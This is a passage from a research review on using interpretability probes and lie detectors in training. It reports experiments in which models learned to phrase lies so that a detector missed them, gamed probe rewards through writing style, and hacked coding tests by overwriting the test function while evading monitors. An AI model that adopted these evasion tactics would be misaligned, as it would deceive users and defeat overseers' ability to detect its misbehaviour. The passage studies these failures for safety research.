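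They are probably right that the response is gradual. Gong and colleagues likewise found that the backups responded more as they removed more of the name movers. But a component with a negative γ can still support the right answer in the intact model, because its effect also depends on its own value. In the paper's appendix, part of an attention head in Mistral has an own value of 0.30 and a γ of −0.08. It adds 0.22 to the right answer in the intact model and 0.39 at a dose of −1. The paper's definition makes it a counterweight, even though it helps in the intact model and helps more when the core fails, as a backup would.

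The backup name movers also seem to help more, at least as a group. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, their direct effect was already positive and roughly tripled, so reduced opposition can't fully explain the increase. But the two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects and swapped activations, while Gong and colleagues reported direct effects after removing heads.

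Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, and found 0.97 logits of repair. About 0.32 came from known copy-suppression heads suppressing less, 0.51 from changes in all the other heads and MLP layers, and the remaining 0.14 or so from the final LayerNorm. Some of the 0.51 may also come from components opposing the right name less, as in anti-erasure by neurons, so it doesn't measure backups alone.

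The dose law also doesn't replace the LayerNorm explanation. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that LayerNorm could explain at most 4.5 percent of the change in the strongest responders in three of the four models. But they swapped activations, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, and they say the calculation doesn't apply to deletions. Their work makes it hard to maintain that backups stay inactive until something breaks, but it doesn't overturn the finding that some components take on more of the computation.

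### What happens when a penalty targets one component

Suppose a developer finds an attention head that does something unwanted, or that works in an unreadable way, and adds a penalty on that head's output to the training loss. Self-repair could help the network reduce the penalty while keeping the head's function.

Suppose the head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits, removing it would lower the penalty by 0.3, and, as a simplification, each logit lost adds 1 to the task loss. Without self-repair, removing the head raises the task loss by 0.5, which is more than the reduction in the penalty, so training keeps it. If self-repair restores 0.3 logits, removal raises the task loss by only 0.2, so training removes the head. The penalty falls to zero, but 60 percent of the head's contribution survives in components that the penalty doesn't cover. Further training could then strengthen those components,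 which would be displacement.

Only part of this argument rests on direct evidence. The ablation studies show that other components can compensate immediately, with no change to their weights. They also show that this can happen when a component is only partly impaired, which matters because a penalty usually weakens a component gradually. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, using a deliberately poor rounding method to illustrate the point. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. The claim that further training would strengthen the backups is an inference, because all these experiments kept the other components' weights fixed.

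How much backups can weaken a penalty probably depends on the function and the size of the model. Rushing and Nanda's observation about induction heads suggests that some functions have no ready backup, so a penalized network would have to learn a replacement from scratch or lose the ability.

Larger models may also compensate less when part of a computation is removed. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models on the task with two names, removing 0.5 logits of direct effect each time. The 410-million-parameter model fully made up for the loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about a quarter of it. One reason is that the larger model's copy-suppression heads had less suppression to release, about 0.2 logits compared with 1.1 in the smaller model.

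The larger model still had backups. In a similar experiment, preventing selected heads from responding increased the damage by about 0.30 logits. Covering 90 percent of the helpful response took 34 heads in the 12-billion-parameter model, but only one in the 1-billion-parameter model. If this pattern holds more widely, backups in large models would be harder to find and to penalise one by one, even though they restore less of the output.

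There is little direct evidence from training. The closest experiments penalise a pattern of attention instead of a particular head. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a penalty on attention between grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. The penalty uses the largest attention weight for each pair of words across all heads and layers, so a network can't avoid it by moving the same pattern to another head. But the network could still pass the information in other ways, such as through a third word.

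*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) adapts this method to stop induction heads from forming in small, two-layer versions of GPT-2. Suppressing them made the models' predictions match human reading behaviour more closely. This improvement can't show whether other parts of the models learned to continue repeated sequences, because it could occur with or without that ability.

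A penalty on attention patterns may leave the underlying function largely intact. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that grammatical information remains available through other pathways when researchers disrupt the heads that track it most closely. As in the other ablation studies, training included no such penalty, so these pathways formed during ordinary training.

Researchers could test whether a penalty on one head moves its function to other components by training two models that differ only in that penalty. They would check whether both can still do the task, then ablate the head in each. If the penalised model does better than the other after the ablation, the penalty has probably led it to rely more on other components, and Gong and colleagues' method could help identify them.

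## When a lie detector helps label the training data, do models become honest or evasive?

The penalties discussed so far act on a network's wiring, neurons, concepts or attention, and deception earned those networks no reward. Cundy and Gleave rewarded a language model for lies that a probe missed, then measured how often it lied after training.

Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD) is a method for developers who can't afford to have experts check every response. According to Cundy in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, carefully checking a single coding transcript could cost thousands of dollars. The developer trains a lie detector on a small expert-labelled sample, then uses it to decide who labels the remaining responses. Those it flags go to an expert, who prefers truthful ones. The rest go to a cheap labeller, who prefers plausible lies, so training still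 rewards lies that the detector misses.

### DolusChat and its labels

The experiment uses DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 conversations that the researchers generated with commercial language models. Each conversation has background facts for an AI assistant, a question from a user, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the assistant runs an app that has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant admits the fault in the truthful answer, but in the deceptive one it denies the fault and mentions that more people are using the app.

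Cundy and Gleave used 5 percent of the examples to train the detector, 5 percent to test the final models and the rest for training. The detector is a logistic regression on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, taken at the end of the response. It multiplies each number in that vector by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the study, the detector scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer 99.3 percent of the time.

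The researchers varied the detector's true positive rate (TPR) by changing the threshold score at which it flags a response. A lower threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms. To catch over 99 percent of lies, the detector had to flag more than 10 percent of truthful answers. In SOLiD, a false alarm wastes an expert's time but doesn't distort the labels, because a truthful answer earns the same reward whether or not the detector flags it.

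No human labellers took part. The researchers simulated them with the rewards described earlier: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the rewards of two answers into the probability that a labeller prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

For an undetected lie against the truth, this is e² / (e² + e) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. For a detected lie it is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e) = 0.37 / (0.37 + 2.72), or about 12 percent. (The paper's text gives 5 percent for detected lies, which doesn't match its own formula.)

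If the detector catches a share t of the lies, a lie wins on average in

0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t = 0.73 − 0.61t

of the comparisons. At a TPR of 70 percent, that is only 30 percent of them. The average falls below one half once the detector catches about 38 percent of lies. Above that point, a model that couldn't tell which lies would get through would do better to be honest.

### Two ways to learn from the labels

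Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, which gave them the reference model for the KL penalty. They then compared two algorithms that differ in how much the model explores.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes eight answers to each prompt. A separate reward model, trained on the labels, scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This is on-policy learning, in which the model learns from its own answers. If one of the eight is a lie that scores well, the model will produce more lies like it.

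Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy. The model writes nothing during training, and only learns to favour the preferred answer in each ready-made pair.

With either algorithm, the detector affects the model only through the labels, never directly as a reward.

### How often the trained models lied

Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response was deceptive, and agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time. The paper looks closely at three trained models, which differed sharply:

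| Model | TPR of the detector in training | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | – | 22% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| Trained with GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| Trained with DPO | 82% | 15% |

Across the full range of detectors, GRPO produced deception rates above 85 percent when the detector's true positive rate (TPR) was below roughly 70 to 75 percent, and under 25 percent when the TPR was above 80 percent. The exact threshold is uncertain, since an appendix to the paper puts it nearer 60 percent. DPO models lied in fewer than 25 percent of responses at realistic TPRs, and their deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. *Avoiding AI Deception*, the researchers' summary, reports that this rate never exceeded 65 percent.

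A rate just under 25 percent is no improvement on the original model's 22 percent. The researchers were surprised that the original model lied so often, but a manual check confirmed it. Many of these lies were trivial or came in scenarios where someone forced the assistant to lie. Of the models in the table, the one trained with GRPO and the 95 percent detector improved most on the original model's rate.

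The 93 percent rate is clear evidence of evasion. At a true positive rate of 57 percent, lies told without regard to the detector would have earned an average reward of only 0.29, compared with 1 for the truth, and the detector scored almost all of this model's responses below the threshold used in training. This is strategic concealment in the sense used here, because changing only the detector's threshold turned a mostly deceptive model into a mostly honest one.

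### Why a better detector led to honesty

Cundy and Gleave's main explanation is that a good detector leaves the reward model few examples of successful lies. The training set has 58,500 pairs, each with one lie. A detector that catches 70 percent of these lies misses about 17,600, one that catches 95 percent misses about 2,900, and one that catches 99 percent misses fewer than 600. When few lies go undetected, the reward model has difficulty learning what they have in common and mostly learns to give lies low scores.

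To test this, the researchers trained a stronger reward model, which learned directly from the true reward of each response instead of inferring rewards from noisy preferences. As expected, it was better at exploiting the detector's mistakes, and the models trained with it became honest only when the detector's TPR was above about 75 percent, instead of 60.

When the lie detector's true positive rate fell from 88 to 70 percent, the share of undetected lies that the stronger reward model recognised rose from about 35 to about 55 percent, and the trained model's deception rate rose from about 25 to about 90 percent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a modest improvement in the reward model could cause so large a rise in deception by itself. GRPO might amplify a small advantage, since each round of training makes successful lies more common among the model's next answers, but the experiment didn't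 isolate this effect.

A high TPR also means that experts see almost every lie. At 95 percent, the labels are nearly those experts would have given without a detector, so it isn't surprising that training on them produces honest models. It is more informative that the model didn't learn to evade the detector from the remaining 5 percent of lies, which the labels still favour.

### Exploration and the KL penalty

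GRPO and DPO used the same prompts, answers and labels, so the difference between them must come from the algorithms. Cundy and Gleave attribute it to exploration. GRPO scores eight of the model's own attempts at each prompt, and comparing them helps the model learn what makes a lie succeed. DPO provides one pair per prompt, which makes it hard for the model to separate the features of a successful lie from those of the question.

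DPO can more easily learn how often labellers prefer lies overall. The researchers note that its deception rate stays much closer than GRPO's to the straight line given by that average preference. This suggests that DPO models learned how often lies were preferred without learning to tailor their lies to the detector. DPO's safety therefore seems to come from being worse at pursuing the reward, which also makes it less attractive to developers. In comprehensive comparisons that Cundy and Gleave cite, on-policy algorithms consistently perform better.

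The KL penalty also made a large difference with GRPO, but only when the detector was weak. At a TPR of about 68 percent, raising the penalty's strength, β, from 0 to 0.5 cut the deception rate from a peak of 95 percent to about 25 percent. The experiment's default was β = 0.1, the value at which the best policy in the earlier worked example almost always lied.

Changing β had much less effect with a detector that caught about 90 percent of lies, so the KL penalty can't be the main reason models were honest in that case. Cundy and Gleave again point to the reward model, which was trained on too few undetected lies to learn to reward them. DPO models were also insensitive to β. In a test with a TPR of about 90 percent, they lied less than 10 percent of the time even when the penalty was extremely weak.

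Under a very weak penalty (β = 0.001), GRPO models also wrote every response from one template, filling in a few details from the context. This looks more like a habit that training reinforced than like a model working out what its overseer would believe. At the default setting, the responses were much more varied and fluent, so a developer couldn't rely on repetitive text as a warning sign.

### What a lower threshold would catch

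Most of the evasive model's lies scored below the detector threshold used in training, but many still scored well above typical truthful answers. A lower threshold would therefore have caught many of them, though with more false alarms.

The share of flagged responses that are false alarms depends on how often the model lies. Suppose a lower threshold catches 80 percent of the remaining lies and flags 10 percent of truthful answers. In 1,000 responses from a model that lies 93 percent of the time, the detector would flag 744 lies and 7 truthful answers. If the model lies 15 percent of the time, like the DPO model in the table, the detector would flag 120 lies and 85 truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave expect many false alarms in the DPO case for this reason. A lower threshold works best on a model that already lies most of the time, but experts could easily identify such a model by checking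 a few dozen of its responses.

The test also reused the detector that had helped label the training data. The researchers recommend additional monitoring with held-out detectors, but they don't report how well a different kind of detector would have caught the evasive lies.

### Changed responses, not rewritten internals

In the main results, the researchers ran each of the trained model's responses through the original model, and the detector scored the original model's activations. A given text therefore gets the same score however the trained model produced it, so changes to the trained model's internals could help it evade the detector only if they also changed what it wrote.

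The experiment therefore shows that models can learn to phrase lies in ways that a fixed detector misses. It provides no evidence of displacement.

The detector responds partly to style. When Cundy and Gleave edited a deceptive answer just enough to make it true, the detector's score fell from above 0.999 to almost zero, so it clearly detects something about truth. It also caught lies written as a poem or in Russian. But a lie they wrote by hand in the style of truthful answers scored only 0.07.

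One evasive response printed in the paper admits the most important fact and misleads only about a related point. It meets the study's definition of deception, so a high deception rate can include many half-truths, which might do less harm than the denials in the original dataset.

### Larger models

Cundy and Gleave's results come from one dataset, and their largest GRPO model had 8 billion parameters. They found no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The main attempt to replicate and extend their work is *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), in which Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues trained Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. Cundy and Gleave are also among its authors, so it is not an independent replication.

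High TPRs again led to mostly honest models and lower ones to more deception, but the transition was more gradual. The follow-up used a different variant of GRPO, trained the reward model for half as long and adjusted β during training to keep every model about equally far from its reference. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the last two changes probably mattered most.

They also used a stricter judge that counts misleading omissions. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a lie detector at a true positive rate of 70 percent, the measured deception rate was 57.5 percent with the original judge's instructions and 74 percent with the stricter ones. The two judges disagreed on 33 responses, and a human who labelled these without seeing either verdict agreed with the stricter judge on 28. The original study may have underestimated deception in its evasive models, which often deceive by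 omission.

At a true positive rate of 99 percent, undetected deception fell from 34 percent in the smallest Llama model to 14 percent in the largest. These figures use a lenient threshold of 0.999 for every model, so the stricter detector used in training might have caught some of the lies counted as undetected.

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the trend as favourable, but much of it probably reflects how honest the models already were. Before this training, the smallest models gave deceptive responses around 80 percent of the time, partly because they made things up, while the largest did so less than 20 percent of the time. SOLiD seems to have improved the small models a great deal and the largest only slightly.

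When the lie detector's true positive rate (TPR) was 80 percent or less, larger reward models were better at favouring undetected lies over honest answers, which should push a model towards deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the honesty of larger reference models made up for this. In a statistical analysis, the reference model's deception rate and the reward model's preference for undetected lies mattered about equally in most conditions. A KL penalty thus preserves whatever honesty the reference model has, but fine-tuning on the preferred answers can make that model less honest. In the example with a TPR of 70 percent, the reference model already lied in 47 percent of responses according to the stricter judge, compared with 30 percent for the original model.

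In the follow-up, the researchers also trained new detectors on the trained models' own activations, for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They found the same rates of undetected deception, within the variation between runs, so the reported rates are not an artefact of using the original model's activations. Training may still have changed the models internally, but the researchers found no sign that such changes made lies harder to detect.

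No other group appears to have repeated the deception experiment. The nearest independent work is *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), which uses probes to choose the preferred answers for DPO. It presents its results as a proof of concept that such training can reduce toxicity and leaves deception to future research.

### Simulated labellers and familiar lies

The set-up is simpler than real training in several ways. Every comparison is between a truthful answer and a lie, and the simulated labellers judge answers on nothing else. Real labellers also reward answers that solve the user's problem, so a model could gain by being useful as well as by lying. DolusChat has no measure of how useful an answer is.

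Lies also make up half of the dataset, so experts could have made lying unprofitable by checking the same number of responses at random. The detector has a clear advantage when lies are rarer. In one of Cundy and Gleave's calculations, 10 percent of responses are lies and the detector catches 80 percent of them. Lying then earns an average reward of −0.4 with the detector, but about 1.5 with the same number of random checks, which is more than telling the truth earns. The calculation assumes that the model hasn't learned to evade the detector.

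Detectors performed much worse when their training data didn't match the task. At a true positive rate of 90 percent, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3 percent of truthful answers for Llama and 1.9 percent for Qwen. Hollinsworth and colleagues then trained detectors on MASK, a dataset of situations that pressure a model to lie. These detectors flagged 3.7 percent of truthful answers for Llama and between 43 and 67 percent for Qwen. The trained models stayed about as honest, but experts would have had to check very many truthful answers. SOLiD-Defer, a variant that penalises every flagged response without consulting an expert, avoids these checks. It matched ordinary SOLiD in the follow-up, even in a test where the detector flagged about half of all truthful answers.

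The most serious limit is that the detectors miss most of the lies a model tells without being instructed to. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually told the models to deceive when creating examples in the models' own words, but about 9 percent of the deceptive responses from the 8-billion-parameter model and 4 percent of those from the 70-billion-parameter one were spontaneous. The detectors separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. At the threshold meant for practical use, however, they caught only 9 percent of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 percent of the larger model's.

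The researchers don't think this proves the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so the judge's label may be debatable. Others misled through omission or euphemism. Researchers at Anthropic point out that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly notes that many so-called deception probes actually learn to detect lies because of their training data.

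These results make the advice to use a detector with a high TPR harder to follow. The TPR that predicted honesty in these experiments was measured on lies like those in the detector's training data. A detector could catch 99 percent of such lies and still miss most of the lies a model tells unprompted, and training would then reward the lies it missed.

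## Can a probe be used as a reward and still work as a monitor?

In SOLiD, the lie detector only determined who would label each response. A developer can also put a probe's score straight into the reward, which is cheaper because training needs no labellers. But the developer may later need the same probe to monitor the finished model, and it will do that poorly if the model has learned to score well on it while still behaving badly.

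### Two ways to improve a probe's score

Reinforcement learning tries to increase the average reward

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes response y, R(y) is the reward for y, and the sum runs over all possible responses. With an outside judge, only π depends on the model's weights. If the reward comes from a probe on the model's own activations, R depends on the weights too, and the product rule gives two terms:

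gradient of J = average of [R(y) × gradient of log π(y)] + average of [gradient of R(y)]

Both averages are over the model's own responses. The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second term changes a response's score without changing its text, by altering the model's activations.

Suppose a model makes a false claim half the time and a true one otherwise. The probe scores the false claim 1 and the true claim 0, and the reward is minus the score, so the average reward is −0.5. The first term of the gradient lowers the probability of the false claim, and halving that probability would raise the average reward to −0.25. The second term lowers the false claim's score. Halving the score would raise the average reward just as much, but the model would make the false claim as often as before.

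Standard policy-gradient algorithms such as GRPO compute only the first term, because they treat the reward as a fixed number for each finished response. No gradient flows back through the probe, so training selects among the responses the model samples and doesn't directly push its activations to fool the probe.

Backpropagating a probe's loss does train the model to change its activations. For a linear probe, the quickest way to lower the score is to move the activations opposite to the probe's direction. If that direction has length 1 and a response scores 3, a shift of 4 lowers the score to −1. The same shift could lower the scores of many responses at once without making any of them better.

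*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports training models with a probe loss as the only signal for better behaviour and a KL penalty to preserve their other abilities. With a fixed probe, the model's activations soon crossed to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but the model kept complying with harmful requests. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful compliance fell substantially, and a freshly trained probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as before. The new behaviour could be odd. One model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

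*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with and without the gradient flowing through the probe. With the gradient, the model stopped exploiting flaws in its reward, but the original probe became much less accurate. A new linear probe could still detect the property, so training had displaced the property's representation rather than removed it. Without the gradient, the original probe remained largely reliable.

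### Why some pressure remains

Dropping the second term doesn't make a probe safe to train on. The first term still reinforces any response that scores well, including a false claim worded so that the probe misclassifies it. Cundy and Gleave's evasive models learned to write such responses even though no gradient flowed through the detector.

The probe can also go out of date. A weight update that changes what the model writes usually changes its activations too, so the same text may get a different score later in training. Without the second term, training doesn't steer these changes towards fooling the probe, but they can still make it less accurate.

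Developers can protect the reward from this drift by keeping a frozen copy of the model from before training and running the probe on that copy's activations as it processes each response. The reward is then a fixed function of the text, so the second term is exactly zero. Cundy and Gleave's detector similarly uses the original model's activations.

Even with a frozen copy, the trained model's activations may drift until the probe no longer works on them. The developer could keep monitoring with the copy, but would then have to run two models.

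### How Goodfire rewarded corrections

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has tested frozen-copy scoring in detail. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations in long factual answers by Gemma-3-12B, an open language model from Google.

Checking such answers takes a lot of work because each contains about 65 claims. The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extract the claims and check them with web searches. It found about 23 percent unsupported, which the researchers count as hallucinations. They then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's verdicts with much less work.

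Two of the probes form a monitor. A localization probe finds the claims in an answer, and a classification probe estimates how likely each claim is to be a hallucination. On held-out data, the classification probe scored a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen supported claim 94 percent of the time.

If the estimate for a claim is at least 0.7, Gemma is told in a separate prompt that a grader has flagged the claim. It then writes a short passage maintaining, correcting or retracting it. One reward probe scores corrections and another scores retractions. The maximum reward is 0.95 for a correction but only about 0.6 for a retraction, because retracting is easier. Maintaining the claim earns no reward, and an illegible passage gets a penalty of 0.2. The frozen copy of Gemma also judges the passages directly, and vague ones get no reward, whatever their probe score.

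During training, all four probes read the frozen copy's activations. Training lasted 360 steps with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.02). The researchers replaced the reference model with the current one every 192 steps, so the penalty didn't keep the model close to its starting point for the whole run.

### What the 58 percent includes

On 999 test prompts, hallucinations fell by 58 percent. This figure describes the trained model working together with its monitor, which flags claims as the model writes. The model then attempts 32 corrections or retractions for each flagged claim, takes the most common type of action, and uses the reward probes to choose the best attempt of that type. Averages over the three training runs show where the reduction comes from:

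| Set-up | Hallucinations per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model, ordinary answers | 15.8 |
| Trained model, corrections inserted into the answer | 9.6 |
| The same, after counting repaired and spoiled claims | 7.4 |

About 10 percentage points of the reduction come from the model hallucinating less even in its ordinary answers. The reward scored only corrections and retractions, so this improvement is a side effect.

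Another 35 points come from inserting corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it. The model then makes fewer false claims later in the answer, partly because it doesn't build on earlier mistakes. But about 3 percent of these answers went wrong. In one, the model wrongly retracted its claim to know about a court case the user had asked about, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said.

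The remaining 13 points are the net effect of correcting and retracting flagged claims. These changes resolved about 3.1 hallucinations per answer but also altered about 0.9 true claims that the monitor had wrongly flagged. The original model stood by such claims 29 to 44 percent of the time, while the trained model almost never did. The reward encouraged this, since maintaining a claim earned nothing even when it was true.

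When the researchers sampled only one correction per flagged claim and kept the corrections out of the answers, hallucinations fell by 31 percent. The original model achieved about the same reduction when the monitor was used and corrections were inserted into its answers. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* post, inserting corrections reduced later hallucinations by 24.9 percent without the new training. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for a little under half of the headline reduction.

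Training with the probe reward still reduced hallucinations more than supervised training did. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on the graded corrections and retractions they had used to train the reward probes. This model's hallucinations fell by 39 percent overall when corrections were inserted, but its ordinary answers contained as many as before. They evaluated only one run of this comparison.

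The probes were also much cheaper. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimate that having Gemini judge every passage would have cost about $344,000 in web searches alone. Gemma's own written verdicts would also have been cheap, but training on them in an earlier version of the experiment made the model hallucinate more.

### Did the probes still work after training?

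The monitor still worked well after training. Reading each model's own activations, it caught about 62 percent of the original model's hallucinations in ordinary answers and about 61 percent of the trained model's. About 88 percent of the claims it flagged in the trained model's answers were hallucinations. In answers with inserted corrections, the share it caught fell from about 62 to 56 percent. The probes may have become less accurate, or the corrections may have prevented the hallucinations that were easiest to detect.

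But the monitoring probes only selected which claims the model would reconsider, and didn't supply the reward. The fact that they still worked after training shows that ordinary drift did little damage, not that a probe would still work if the model were trained to optimise that probe's score.

The evidence on the reward probes is weaker. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among the 32 attempts twice, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's. Either way, the chosen attempts resolved about 55 percent of the hallucinations the monitor had caught. The researchers conclude that the probes ranked the attempts similarly on both sets of activations.

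However, a single attempt with no selection succeeded about 52 percent of the time, so a probe that had become useless on the trained model might have lowered the success rate by only a few points. Comparing each probe's scores with Gemini's verdicts before and after training would be a more sensitive test.

### How hard was the test?

In Goodfire's task, the model earned its reward by correcting or retracting claims that the monitor had flagged, so it gained nothing by hiding a hallucination from the monitor. In the DolusChat experiments, by contrast, an undetected lie earned twice as much reward as the truth.

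The model could also have cheated by writing false corrections that the reward probe scored highly. Gemini's checks suggest this wasn't the main effect of training, because the success rate of single attempts rose from about 17 to 52 percent. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes. If it made systematic mistakes, the probes could have learned them, training could have rewarded them, and the evaluation would have missed them. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes large errors of this kind less likely.

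Goodfire concludes that it was much easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations. The experiment doesn't support this comparison. The frozen copy determined every score, so the trained model would have gained nothing by changing its own representations, however easy that was. A fair comparison would need a reward that the model could raise by changing either one. Goodfire does call the result "only a first data point" in its post, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimisation might lead to evasion.

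Training also changed the model only modestly. Its predictions differed from the original model's by an average of 0.013 to 0.019 nats per token, depending on the text. Changing a 50–50 choice to a 60–40 one makes a difference of about 0.02 nats. A probe is more likely to keep working after training if the model barely changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) left out models trained only by reinforcement learning for this reason. The checkpoints available for the study had activations almost identical in direction to those of the original models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction.

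Fel and colleagues provide further evidence for using frozen copies, with harmfulness rather than hallucination as the target. They compared rewards from a fixed direction in a frozen copy's activations with a method that backpropagated through continuously updated probes. At the same level of general ability, the frozen-copy rewards produced less harmful models and kept harmfulness easier to detect. This evidence isn't independent of the hallucination results, because Fel and colleagues also work at Goodfire.

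### Penalising sycophancy

Before these experiments, Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, subtracted a probe's score from a reward to discourage models from telling users what they wanted to hear. Their probe read the reward model's activations. They set the penalty's strength, λ, so that across responses to the same prompt, the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward.

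To test the penalty, the researchers asked a language model for feedback on poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. The model wrote up to 32 responses to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 then judged how much the stated opinion changed the tone of the feedback. With their main reward model, choosing from more responses made the feedback more sycophantic under the original reward but less sycophantic under the penalised one.

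This was a much weaker test of evasion than reinforcement learning, because the language model's weights never changed. Choosing the best of 32 responses can make any response at most 32 times as likely. If the model originally wrote a response that fooled the probe once in 100,000 attempts, selection would produce it at most about once in 3,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning can keep making such a response more likely until it becomes common.

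### When a probe rewards style

Using a probe as the reward clearly failed in a small student project at Stanford. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. A linear probe could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly. But when the probe's score was the only reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 steps, while the share of correct solutions fell from 57 to 32 percent.

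The probe had partly learned to recognise a style of writing that usually accompanied correct solutions. In a second run, which started from a less accurate model, every response eventually had at least three stock features of careful reasoning, such as numbered steps or the phrase "let me", though few of the answers were right. Yeung and Ramaswamy blame the model's "gradient access" to the probe, but their algorithm used the score only as a number and passed no gradients through the probe, so selection among responses was enough to cause the failure.

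Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check prevented the collapse. This works because a wrong answer can then get very little reward, but a developer with an exact check hardly needs the probe. The project is weak evidence because it involved one tiny model and a narrow task, but it suggests one reason Goodfire's probes did better. Nearly three quarters of the corrections used to train Goodfire's correction probe had failed to fix the error, so the probe could learn from many plausible but wrong corrections.

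### Penalising reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, is a harder test because the model can gain reward by evading the monitor. In one coding environment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, can pass by overwriting the function that tests its code. Without a monitor, it learned to do this on about 79 percent of test problems. In early experiments, penalizing responses that a probe flagged kept the rate at zero in all three runs, while discarding them failed in one run out of three.

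A penalty has to be large enough to make up for the monitor's misses. Suppose a response earns 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests, and the monitor catches 90 percent of hacks. With a penalty of 3, a hack earns 0.5 if caught and 3.5 if missed, an average of 0.8. An honest attempt that fails the tests earns 0.5, so hacking still earns more on average. With a penalty of 4, the average for a hack falls to −0.1.

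This solution works only if the misses are random. If the monitor tends to miss hacks in long responses, for example, the model can learn to write long responses and earn 3.5 no matter how large the penalty is. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models learned to exploit systematic flaws in probes and language model judges, even when these monitors were highly accurate. Monitors that revealed more information during training suppressed hacking better, but models evaded them more often.

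One flaw in the researchers' early probes was that their scores depended on response length. These probes averaged activations over the whole response or read only the last token, and models easily evaded them as responses grew longer during training. The researchers switched to probes that learn which tokens to attend to, whose scores depended much less on length. They then applied these lessons to two other environments, where a model could earn reward by flattering users in a medical chat or by inventing details in biographies. The improved monitors cut reward hacking from 70–100 percent to zero.

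A hacking rate of zero is what a developer wants from a reward, but it makes the probe hard to evaluate as a monitor because the trained model no longer produces hacks to test it on. Researchers can still give the trained model hacks written by another model and see whether the probe flags them, but these may differ from any the trained model would write itself.

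## Should interpretability tools be used in training at all?

Once training has pushed a probe's scores down, a developer can't tell from that probe whether the bad behaviour has gone or become harder to detect. Some researchers conclude that nobody should train on interpretability tools. Others would accept losing one tool if different ones remain, and others think nobody yet knows how large the loss is.

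### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the basic objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned ones that the detector misses. He concluded, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) proposes a rule that developers should train a model only on its output. Under this rule, they never train on the method the model used to produce that output, or on what interpretability techniques reveal about the method, because they need those techniques to find out when the model is misbehaving.

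The rule rests on two claims. The first is that the model may keep misbehaving in ways the detector misses. The second is that training can make the detector's scores less informative, even if it also improves the model. A low score is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest model would probably have scored high, so if training lowers the scores of honest and dishonest models alike, a low score no longer distinguishes them.

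This reasoning also applies to outputs, since developers judge models by their outputs too. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts this and objects even to ordinary training on human feedback, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Few developers could follow that advice, because most of their methods for shaping behaviour reward outputs that look good to some judge.

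### Penalising bad intent in written reasoning

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from text rather than activations. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a second model can check it for signs of bad intent.

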